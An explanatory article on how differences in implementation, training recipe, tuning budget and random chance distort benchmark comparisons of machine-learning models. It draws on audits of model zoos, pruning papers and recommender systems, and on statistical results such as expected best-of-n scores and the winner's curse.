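# How inconsistent implementations and training schemes distort benchmark comparisons of machine-learning models

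## What a benchmark comparison measures and where implementations differ

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to score and rank models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes four parts: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset with a standard division into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of evaluation images that a model identifies correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

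Benchmark rules constrain evaluation much more tightly than training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sums up the convention as "anything goes" on the training set, followed by a ranking on the test set. This freedom does little harm if the only aim is to find a model that predicts well, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the ranking as evidence for the idea behind the winning model. A new model and its baseline (the existing model it is compared against) often differ in many other ways, and any difference that could explain the result is a confound. For example, one implementation may contain extra layers, or one model may have trained for six times as long.

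A model family is a group of networks that share a central idea. In the residual network, or ResNet, an image classifier from 2015, that idea is the shortcut connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. An implementation is a specific program for such a network, including its data handling, layers and numerical routines. The training recipe is the set of choices that govern training: the data and its augmentation (random alterations such as cropping), the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights, the schedule, the length of training, and the regularisation that discourages memorising. Evaluation gives the trained model a score, and the pipeline includes all the steps from raw data to that score.

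Evaluation settings alone can determine a model's score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum response length. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), but 0.08% with a limit of 8, because it almost never reached an answer.

### Where implementations of one family diverge

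Programs within a family differ in how they manage data, in their architecture and in how they train. *A Comprehensive Benchmark on Spectral GNNs* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the same three differences for graph neural networks, which learn from networks of connected items.

Implementations can differ in how they store and split data. One program may store a graph as a list of connected pairs and another as a sparse matrix, which records only the non-zero entries. Their predictions should agree up to rounding, but their running time and memory use may differ. If the programs also split the data differently, their scores are hard to compare because they come from different test items. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) therefore calls for one canonical, non-overlapping division into training, validation and test data.

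Preprocessing can matter far more. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, combined 11 forecasting models with 16 preprocessing pipelines on about 29,000 time series. Their main metric divides a model's average error by that of a naive forecast, so lower scores are better. Informer, a neural network, scored 106.75 on the raw series and 3.12 after differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous value. Differencing also lowered the score of linear regression from 2.87 to 2.27, but raised that of N-BEATS, another neural network, from 4.65 to 5.91.

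Many forecasting benchmarks apply only simple scaling, which suits models with built-in preprocessing. The classical ARIMA method, for instance, does its own differencing. With scaling alone, a plain multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) had the ninth-best average rank of the 11 models. It had the best average rank when Galindo Padilha and colleagues picked the best of the 16 preprocessing pipelines separately for each series. The second ranking is good evidence that the order of the models depends on preprocessing. It is weak evidence of the right order, because it relies on hindsight and because taking the lowest of 16 errors favors a model whose errors vary widely.

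Even the way a program loads test data can change a model's score. Programs feed data to a model in batches, and the last batch is often incomplete. For example, 1,000 test items in batches of 64 make fifteen full batches and one of 40. If the program drops the last batch, it scores the model on only 960 items. If it keeps that batch but takes a plain average over batches, those 40 items get 6.25% of the weight, although they make up 4% of the data. According to *XCTFormer* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model, many older works dropped the last batch, while recent ones more often keep it and weight each batch by its size. *K²VAE* (2025), another forecasting paper, keeps the last batch for every baseline because dropping it can introduce errors that depend on the test batch size.

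Architectures differ openly in depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of values each layer computes), but other differences don't show in the model's name. The original ResNet-50, for example, reduces the resolution of its internal image in a 1×1 convolution, while version 1.5 does so in a 3×3 convolution. According to the model page PyTorch's *ResNet50*, version 1.5 is about half a percentage point more accurate but processes about 5% fewer images per second. The standard torchvision library supplies version 1.5 under the plain name ResNet, according to a note on the documentation page PyTorch's *ResNet*.

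*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) describes a more consequential case. Some forecasting networks apply the same weights to every series in a collection, while others add a few weights specific to each series. TimeMixer has such extra weights in its normalisation module, but this is apparent only from its code. Moretti and colleagues ran several models with and without the extra weights. In its usual form, TimeMixer had a mean squared error of 0.151 on a dataset of electricity use, compared with 0.154 for its competitor iTransformer, which normally lacks the extra weights. But iTransformer had the lower error both when the two models had the extra weights (0.139 against 0.151) and when neither did (0.154 against 0.180).

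TimeMixer performs slightly better than iTransformer when each model is in its usual form, but iTransformer performs better when both models have the extra weights or neither does. The same reversal occurs in the weather data. The extra weights don't always help, since they raised iTransformer's error on road traffic from 0.409 to 0.435.

The training pipeline can vary even more. A program may train on all the data at once (full-batch) or on small portions in turn (mini-batch), and the choice affects both memory use and learning. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) compares five earlier recipes for training ResNet-50 with three new ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the original recipe had the lowest accuracy, 75.3%, with 90 passes over the data (epochs) and batches of 256 images. The highest, 80.4%, came from a recipe with 600 epochs, batches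 of 2,048, a different optimiser and much heavier augmentation. Wightman and colleagues meant to vary only the recipe, but their ResNet-50 is version 1.5, so the implementation may account for a little of the 5.1-point spread.

Researchers also choose when to stop training and which version of the network to report. Wightman and colleagues used the network from the end of training. They argue that picking the best intermediate version would have much the same effect as picking a lucky seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

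Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. In two runs that differed only in the learning rate, accuracy was 78.24% at 0.002 and 79.85% at 0.005. The tuning budget, the number of trials or the amount of computation spent on the search, varies from paper to paper. *K²VAE* allows each method up to eight sets of hyperparameters. *XCTFormer* uses settings from official repositories where they exist, and copies some baseline scores from an earlier paper with the same experimental setting. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato et al. (2026) trained about 5,000 networks in hyperparameter searches for eight models on 14 datasets. They concluded that new models can stop appearing to advance the state of the art after slight changes to the experimental setup or the metric.

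### Breaking down an observed gap

Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as f(A, T, N), a function of the architecture A, the training setting T and the measurement noise N. Their noise term includes the luck of picking the best of many attempts. A somewhat finer breakdown of the gap between two models is:

observed gap = idea + implementation + recipe + tuning + chance

Each term is the part of the gap that comes from that kind of difference. For example, ResNet-50-D, a variant of ResNet-50 with a few altered layers, has a published accuracy of 79.3%, which is 3.2 points higher than the torchvision ResNet-50's 76.1%. When Wightman and colleagues trained both networks with the same recipe, the gap was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6 points, depending on which of three recipes they used. Most of the published gap therefore had little to do with the altered layers. Chance may account for some of the rest.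 Under the longest recipe, ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.14 points across ten seeds. If the variant's accuracy varies as much, a gap of 0.3 points is only about 1.5 standard deviations of the difference between two single runs.

The formula is useful, but its terms need not add, because a recipe can help one architecture more than another. Wightman and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, an image transformer with roughly as many parameters as ResNet-50. They tuned one recipe for each network, A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S, using the same number of epochs and batch size. They then trained both networks with each recipe.

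| Network | Accuracy with A2 | Accuracy with T2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

ResNet-50 leads DeiT-S by 0.3 points under the A2 training recipe and trails it by 1.2 under T2. Moving from ResNet-50 with A2 to DeiT-S with T2 gains 0.5 points. If the architecture changes first, it contributes −0.3 and the recipe +0.8. If the recipe changes first, it contributes −0.7 and the architecture +1.2. Both orders give the same total, but the new architecture hurts in the first and helps in the second. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it is 1.5 points, three times the total gain.

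The result also depends on the test images. On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 photographs, DeiT-S scored higher under both recipes, though by only 0.2 points under A2.

### What the common measures leave out

Accuracy is the share of evaluation items that a model gets right. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general form, the average error of a model f over an evaluation set D:

R̂(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

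Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for a prediction. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is 1 − R̂(f). The formula does not include the resources used to train or run the model, or the number of earlier attempts.

Running time is the elapsed time of a run and does not account for the amount of hardware used. In the experiments of Wightman and colleagues, ResNet-101 finished the 600-epoch recipe in 74 hours on eight GPUs, while the shallower ResNet-50 took 110 hours on four. ResNet-101 therefore finished sooner but used more GPU-hours, 592 compared with 440.

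FLOPs count the floating-point operations that a model performs. The count is the same on any machine, but it leaves out the time spent moving data and how well the hardware handles a given kind of layer. Throughput, the amount of work finished per second, reflects both but depends on the GPU, the software and the batch size. It also doesn't show how long a single item takes. The image classifiers EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50 need 4.2 billion and 4.1 billion operations per image, respectively. On the same GPU and with the same batch size, Wightman and colleagues measured 561 images per second for EfficientNet-B4 and 2,537 for ResNet-50.

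Peak memory is the most memory that a run occupies at any moment. EfficientNet-B4 reached 5,058 MB in that test and ResNet-50 only 1,155 MB, although EfficientNet-B4 has fewer parameters. A peak figure doesn't show how long the run needed that much memory, and a GPU figure excludes main memory (RAM). A peak measured during prediction also doesn't apply to training. Zhu, Akrout and colleagues (2018), in *TBD*, found that the intermediate results of a network's layers took 70–90% of the memory in training for all the models they measured. When a trained model only makes predictions, its weights take up most of the memory. Training memory depends heavily on the batch size and on what the program stores.

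### Comparing systems and comparing ideas

A benchmark comparison can legitimately be used to find out which complete system works better or which idea works better. The 3.2-point gap between the published ResNet-50 and the published ResNet-50-D is real, and its origin hardly matters to someone choosing between them. However, the same comparison is an unfair test of the altered layers.

When a benchmark compares whole systems, the user's needs determine which properties are fixed and which are compared. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* separates constraints, which are fixed bounds, from metrics, which are used to compare systems. One benchmark may require a minimum accuracy and measure throughput, while another on the same dataset ranks systems by accuracy alone.

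Comparing the ideas behind models requires more assumptions than estimating each model's error. Freiesleben and Zezulka set three conditions for treating a score as an estimate of a model's error on new data. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, its items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. They add that such scores can support conclusions about which architectures or hyperparameters lead to lower error. This seems too generous, because none of the three conditions requires the competing models to have had comparable training recipes or tuning.

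Verma grades comparisons by how much they control. A first test ran two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on different versions of the same software, so it compared only complete systems. On a common version, Qwen3-8B processed 2.65 to 5.16 times as many tokens per second as Qwen3.5-9B. This is a controlled result about two models under one workload, but the models still differ in architecture, training, size and tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens). A stronger comparison would also match training, size and tokenizer, and the strongest would change only the component being studied.

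It is less clear what recipe would be fair, because a common recipe removes one difference but may still suit one model better. The transformer ViT-B has a published accuracy of 81.8%, but reached only 80.4% and 79.8% under the two longer recipes that Wightman and colleagues designed for ResNet-50. Ideally, they would train each architecture with its best possible recipe, but they concede that this is out of reach. Equal tuning budgets are a practical substitute, although the same number of trials may help one model more than another.

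### Kinds of evidence

Studies of these problems hold different things fixed, which limits what each can show. Retraining models is the most direct way to compare the ideas behind them, but it is difficult to choose a fair training recipe. Experiments that vary a single training choice give stronger evidence about cause, but they may miss how that choice interacts with the ones held fixed.

| Kind of study | What stays fixed | What varies |
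|---|---|---|
| Statistical theory | Assumptions about how scores arise | Tuning effort and random variation |
| Audits | The models and papers as published | Any mixture of idea, implementation, recipe and tuning |
| Repeated training | The model and its nominal recipe | Seed, software or hardware |
| Cost measurements | The task and, ideally, the hardware | Model, backend (the software that does the core computation) or batch size |
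| Retraining | Data and a common recipe or tuning budget | The competing models |
| Single-factor experiments | Everything except one training choice | That choice |
| Tests of finished models | The trained weights | Prompts, scoring software or the program around the model |

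## Theory of how tuning effort and chance change a ranking

Probability theory can describe the parts of an observed score gap that come from tuning and chance, without any details of the models. Researchers usually train a model many times with different hyperparameters and report the best result. More attempts give a higher best score on average, even if the method is no better.

### The expected best of n trials

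Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived the expected best score for random search, in which a program draws each set of hyperparameters independently from the same distribution. Let V be the validation score of one trial, meaning its score on data reserved for choosing between settings. The best of n trials is at most v only if every trial is at most v. Since the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply:

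P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

The probability that the best score is exactly v is this value minus the probability that all n scores are below v. Weighting each possible score by its probability gives the expected best:

E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

In practice, researchers estimate P(V ≤ v) as the share of completed trials that scored v or less. They can then plot the expected best score against n to get a tuning curve without further training.

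Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average. It amounts to drawing n scores with replacement, so it can count the same trial twice. Suppose three trials scored 70, 72 and 77, and n is 2. The formula gives 74.6, while the average best score over the three possible pairs of different trials is 75.3. Averaging over sets of n different trials in this way is unbiased. In a simulation based on two real document classifiers, with 25 trials each, the formula's bias was large enough to put the wrong classifier ahead for n between 20 and 25.

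Tuning curves are also uncertain. Tang and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from the bootstrap, a standard resampling method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) introduced the first confidence bands for these curves. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) found that, in tests with 48 trials, bands of this kind became uninformative after 8. Bands that assume a particular shape for the scores near the optimum remained informative beyond all 48 trials, but they depend on that assumption.

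### Gaps that come from tuning alone

Suppose two methods are equally good, and their trial scores follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The expected best score then depends only on the number of trials.

| Trials | Expected best score, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.04 |

A research group that tries 5 settings for the baseline and 50 for its own method can expect a gap of about 1.1 points in favor of its own method. Each of the 55 trials is equally likely to produce the highest score, so the group's method will lead with probability 50/55, or 91%. Additional trials have a diminishing effect, so going from 50 to 500 adds only 0.8 points.

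Even when two methods get the same number of tuning trials, their ranking can depend on that number, because the expected gain from tuning is proportional to the spread of a method's scores. Suppose one method's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another's with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. The second method has the lower expected best score after three trials each (0.69 against 0.85) but the higher one after four (1.06 against 1.03).

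Dodge and colleagues found a real case of this in sentiment classification. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network with fewer than about 10 trials, but the network did better with larger budgets. An average trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU, so equal numbers of trials meant very different amounts of computation. In another experiment, where they measured the budget in time, the best of three ways of representing words changed twice as the budget grew from under 2 hours to 10 days.

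A win is easier to interpret when the winner had the smaller tuning budget, because more tuning for the winner would not reverse the result. If the winner had the larger budget, the gap could come from the model, the budget or both.

### Better settings and lucky noise

A high validation score may come from a better setting or from luck with the validation data. The score of trial i can be written as

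Yᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ

where qᵢ is the true quality of the trained model and eᵢ is the luck. If both are normal and independent, the best trial's expected lead over the mean divides in proportion to their variances. In the example above, suppose that luck accounts for half the variance. The best of 50 trials is then 2.25 points above the mean on validation data but only 1.12 on a fresh test set. The best of 5 falls from 1.16 to 0.58, and the gap between the methods shrinks from 1.09 to 0.54.

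The fresh test set removes the luck because its errors played no part in choosing the winner. The other 0.54 points remain because the longer search really did find a better setting. The resulting model is better, but this is no evidence for the idea behind it, because the baseline would have gained as much from the same search. A lucky training seed can also raise the score on a fresh test set, since weights that are good remain good on new data. That advantage disappears only when someone retrains the model with another seed.

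Noise can also lead researchers to choose a worse setting, and a fresh test will reveal the lower score without restoring the better setting. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and define it as

overtuning = test error of the current choice − lowest test error among all choices so far

Here a "choice" is a setting that had the best validation score at some point in the search. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies, leaving out runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. The frequency of overtuning varied greatly between studies. In the study they analysed most closely, it was less common with larger datasets and with repeated cross-validation, which averages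 scores over several divisions of the data.

### The winner's curse

Leaderboards have the same problem even if nobody tunes a model on the benchmark. If a model solves 79.2% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points (√(0.792 × 0.208 / 500)). The top-ranked model has probably been lucky with the tasks, so its score tends to overstate its ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

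Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, proved that when several models are tied for the highest true ability, the winner's expected excess is approximately

excess ≈ δ / √N

where N is the number of tasks and δ depends on the number of tied models and how their scores vary together. Halving the excess therefore takes about four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks private does not reduce it.

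To estimate how much chance inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 268 tasks with replacement and re-ranked the 173 entries. Each time, they recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on all 500. The estimated excess was 0.9 points for the two entries tied for first place. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

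Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues tested their correction by choosing a winner on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It does not cover other sources of inflation, such as repeated submissions or test questions that leaked into the training data.

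Searching for a good prompt for an already trained language model can also create a winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the relevant quantity is the expected score on new questions after running the whole search with a given budget. Their method, SIREN, starts from a fixed shortlist of prompts. It repeatedly splits the evaluation questions in two, uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results.

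Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the best prompt's score gave a result 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's result was within 0.2 points of the reference. However, the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives a prompt with 35% accuracy only about 5% more weight than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, and part of the 3.1 points is a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one.

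Another of their baselines gives a better estimate of the luck. It picks a single best prompt on half the questions, scores it on the other half, and repeats this ten times. Its average scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below those of the simple method. This gap probably overstates the luck a little, because choosing on half the questions also leads to slightly worse prompts.

### How many runs a comparison needs

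When researchers can retrain the models, they can reduce chance by averaging over k seeds. If single runs of methods A and B have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is

SE = √((σ_A² + σ_B²) / k)

At the usual 5% level, a two-sided test requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, an observed gap of half a point meets this threshold with 31 runs of each method. But with that many runs, a true gap of half a point would pass the test only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 63 runs of each method.

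| Standard deviation of one run | Runs per method for an observed 0.5-point gap to pass | Runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true 0.5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 points | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 points | 8 | 16 |
| 1 point | 31 | 63 |

These figures are valid only if the standard deviation is known, and one or two runs are too few to establish it. The first row uses the spread across seeds that Wightman and colleagues found for ResNet-50.

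Seeds are only one source of variance. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source at a time on five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the initial weights.

Ideally, researchers would repeat the entire search for every run. With T trials per search, this takes about k × T trainings. A common shortcut is to search once and reuse the chosen settings, which takes only about k + T. But the runs then share the luck of that one search, so their scores are correlated. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of their mean is

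V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

As k grows, the first term approaches zero, but the second approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.1, for example, 100 runs are equivalent to only about 9 independent ones.

Changing more things between runs lowers the correlation between their results, which makes the average more precise. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the initial weights, averaging 100 runs was at most as precise as averaging about 2 independent repetitions of the full procedure. When they changed everything except the hyperparameters, it was as precise as averaging between 2 and 100 repetitions, depending on the task. The 100 runs with fixed hyperparameters took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the full procedure.

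A gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore ask how often A beats B in a single pair of runs, and suggest 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. They recommend at least 29 pairs to test this. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of one point, a half-point gap corresponds to about 64%, which is below the threshold no matter how many runs are used to measure it.

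### The choice of search space

More runs don't help if the search leaves out the settings that one method needs. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this with two optimisers, SGD and Adam. SGD applies one learning rate to all weights, while Adam adapts the step size for each weight. They first repeated an earlier experiment that tuned only the learning rate, and SGD produced the more accurate image classifier. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's update rule, the two optimisers performed about equally well.

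Significance tests could not have prevented the contradiction. They measure the variation within a chosen search space, but researchers don't draw the space itself at random. Cooper and colleagues instead call a procedure deceptive if someone with a computing budget t could use it to reach either of two opposite conclusions. In their notation, a procedure is safe if

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

Here p is a claim such as "SGD beats Adam", B means that the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ means that some choice of search within the budget could lead to that conclusion.

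Their proposed defense divides the trials of a random search into groups and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They proved that this works with enough groups, provided that the permitted search distributions do not differ too much. This strong condition excludes the disagreement in their example, where one search fixed ε and the other varied it.

Cooper and colleagues also tested a looser version based on majority votes in random subsets of the trials. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. This was enough to reject the claim under a 75% threshold, but the result was inconclusive under an 80% threshold.

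Which search was fairer is also debatable. Adam divides each step by a measure of recent gradients plus ε, and the final search used values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². With ε that large, the gradient measure hardly matters, so Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum (a running average of past steps). The wider search gives the Adam software its best chance of performing well, but it no longer tests whether adapting the step size helps.

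### What the formulas need from measurement

These formulas don't give the size of the effects in a real comparison. The 1.1-point gap between 5 and 50 trials assumes a standard deviation of one point, and would be 0.11 points if the standard deviation were 0.1. Real trial scores may be far from normally distributed, and researchers who tune by hand choose each trial based on the last, which violates the assumption that trials are independent. The share of luck in the scores and the correlation between runs also differ from task to task.

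The number of trials is also often unknown. The original paper on BiDAF, a question-answering model, did not report how the model was tuned. Dodge and colleagues estimated that random search would need 55 trials, or 18 days on a GPU, to match its published score. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched.

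## Audits of released models and published papers

An audit examines models or papers as released, usually without retraining anything, so it can cover dozens of models or hundreds of papers. The drawback is that two released models tend to differ in several ways at once.

### Image classifiers with the same name

Engineers often choose a trained network by name and download it from a public collection, or model zoo. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin et al., 2022) compared four such collections: TensorFlow Model Garden, ONNX Model Zoo, Torchvision and Keras Applications. For the 36 image-classification architectures that at least two of the collections offered, it compared the versions' ImageNet accuracy, computation and layers.

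The collections reported accuracy for 35 of the architectures. For 12 of these, the best and worst versions differed by more than 0.96 percentage points, and the largest gap was 2.62. Random seeds probably can't explain gaps this large. If accuracy varies across seeds as much as Wightman and colleagues found for ResNet-50, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, and 0.96 is nearly five times that. Other architectures and recipes may vary more.

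Some gaps were large enough to reverse the order of networks within a family. Torchvision's 101-layer ResNet V1 scored 77.37% accuracy, while Keras's 152-layer version scored 76.6%. In the original ResNet paper, the deeper network was 0.32 points more accurate. Torchvision's own 152-layer version scored 78.31%, so the extra layers do not seem to explain Keras's lower score. Part of the gap may come from the version 1.5 design, which Torchvision supplies under the plain name ResNet and which adds about half a point of accuracy to the 50-layer network. Training may account for much of the rest, but Montes and colleagues did not compare training recipes.

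They also took the accuracies from the collections without measuring them again. In *MLHarness*, Chang, Pu and colleagues (2021) ran some of the same networks on their own machines and got 77.37% and 78.31% for Torchvision's 101-layer and 152-layer ResNets. These results support Torchvision's side of the comparison, but *MLHarness* did not test Keras's version.

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) examined 500 popular sentiment-classification models on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share models. They concluded that about 88% of the developers had overstated their model's performance, and that about 80% of the models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation. Only about 15% of the models came with a named training dataset. The 88% may not all have exaggerated, because a model can also score lower in a new test when the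 test data differ.

Chang and colleagues also compared two versions each of VGG16 and VGG19, older image classifiers with 16 and 19 layers. One version of each came from TensorFlow Model Garden and the other from GluonCV, a collection for the MXNet library.

| Network | TensorFlow version | MXNet version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 70.96% | 72.85% |
| VGG19 | 71.06% | 73.81% |

VGG19's three extra layers appear to add 0.1 points in the TensorFlow versions and 1.0 in the MXNet versions. Someone who compared MXNet's VGG16 with TensorFlow's VGG19 would conclude that the extra layers subtract 1.8 points.

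The TensorFlow networks ran on a CPU and the MXNet networks on a GPU, so their speeds (9.3 and 100 images per second for VGG16) can't be used to compare the implementations. The hardware is unlikely to have affected accuracy. When Chang and colleagues ran Torchvision's ResNet-50 on six combinations of hardware and software, two of them without a GPU, its accuracy stayed between 76.130% and 76.132%. The remaining possible causes of the VGG gaps are the layers, the training and the preprocessing of the test images.

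### Causes of the differences in computation

Montes and colleagues' second measure, which they call "latency", is a count of FLOPs and therefore a poor guide to elapsed time. It is still a good way to detect that two networks with the same name differ. For 8 of the 36 architectures, the version with the most operations had over 10% more than the version with the fewest.

The largest difference was in SqueezeNet 1.0, a network designed to be small. Torchvision's version needed 819 million operations, 2.31 times as many as ONNX's. ONNX advertised SqueezeNet 1.1 as needing 2.4 times less computation than 1.0, but its versions of the two networks needed the same number of operations. Montes and colleagues concluded that ONNX was offering SqueezeNet 1.1 under both names.

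Three networks of the ResNet V2 family had over 85% more operations in TensorFlow Model Garden than in the collection with the lowest count. The main reason is the size of the input image. The original paper used images of 224 × 224 pixels, while TensorFlow Model Garden used 299 × 299. A convolution repeats the same calculation at each position in the image, so its cost grows roughly with the area:

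(299 / 224)² = 89,401 / 50,176 ≈ 1.78

The larger images alone should therefore add about 78%.

Altered layers probably account for some of the remaining difference. Keras's 50-layer ResNet V2 has pooling operations in its shortcut connections that the original design lacks, and some of its convolutions move across the image in larger steps. It needs 3.49 billion operations, compared with 4.12 billion for ONNX's version, but its reported accuracy is slightly higher, at 76% against 75.81%. This gap doesn't show that the alterations improved the network, because it is within the variation between random seeds and the two versions may have been trained differently.

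Montes and colleagues found changed layers in other well-known networks. Torchvision's AlexNet lacks the original paper's normalisation layers and has 64 filters in its first layer instead of 96. They also report that the 101-layer ResNet V1 has convolutions in its shortcut connections in ONNX and Keras, but not in Torchvision or TensorFlow Model Garden.

### Settings and definitions that vary between papers

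Training settings are also inconsistent across research papers. *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings used for 13 methods of training graph neural networks with many layers. Stacking layers tends to make the items in a graph indistinguishable to the network, and most of the methods are designed to prevent this. The listed settings are all for one dataset, Cora, which consists of scientific papers linked by citations.

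| Setting | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 50 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.000166 | 0.01 |
| Dropout (share of values randomly set to zero in training) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Width of the hidden layers | 16 | 1,024 |

The range in epochs may exaggerate the difference in actual training, since some programs stop early when the validation score no longer improves. Readers can't tell from the published scores how much of a method's performance comes from its central idea and how much from a network up to 64 times as wide, though different settings are not unfair in themselves.

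Chen and colleagues retrained the networks with common settings and averaged the results over 100 runs. In their comparison of skip connections, the most accurate graph convolutional network on Cora had two layers and no skip connections (82.4%). With a simplified type of layer, however, the best network had 32 layers and skip connections (83.9%). Whether depth helped therefore depended on the type of layer.

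Pruning removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller or faster, usually followed by further training. Papers on pruning varied even in the names and measures they used. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected results from 81 papers and found 49 datasets, 132 architectures and 195 combinations of the two. The most common combination, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers made no comparison with an earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared their method with just one.

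Many papers used the name "VGG-16" for a modified network with smaller or missing final layers, or with extra normalisation. The term "compression ratio" had two meanings. If pruning reduces a network to a fifth of its size, the ratio is 5 under the standard definition (original size divided by compressed size), but 0.8 under a formula that many pruning researchers used. Three papers reported 371, 724 and 1,500 million operations, respectively, for the unpruned AlexNet on ImageNet. Anyone who used the 1,500 million figure for the original network, but counted the pruned network's operations by the method that gave 371 million, could report a fourfold speedup without removing any parameters.

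These figures cover papers up to about 2019 from a field that had no standard benchmark, so they are not rates for machine learning in general.

### Weak baselines in recommender systems

A new method can also look better than it is because its competitors are poorly tuned. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods for recommending items such as films or articles, all published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of only 7 with reasonable effort. They compared these 7 with simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already likes, and gave each simple method 35 tuning trials.

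Simple methods often outperformed six of the seven neural ones. The seventh, Mult-VAE, was 10–20% better than the best simple method. But on the Netflix film ratings, it scored 0.3756 on the main ranking measure, only slightly above the 0.3745 scored by SLIM, a linear model from 2011.

The neural methods used the settings that their developers had reported as best for the same datasets. However, the audit did not equalise tuning budgets, and the size of the developers' searches is mostly unknown. The comparison is therefore best read as a test of the published claims of progress, which a well-tuned simple method is enough to undermine.

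The audit also found that the code for two methods, MCRec and NeuMF, used test scores to choose the number of training epochs. The paper on another method, CMN, included no information about how the baselines were tuned. On one of that paper's own datasets, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for CMN.

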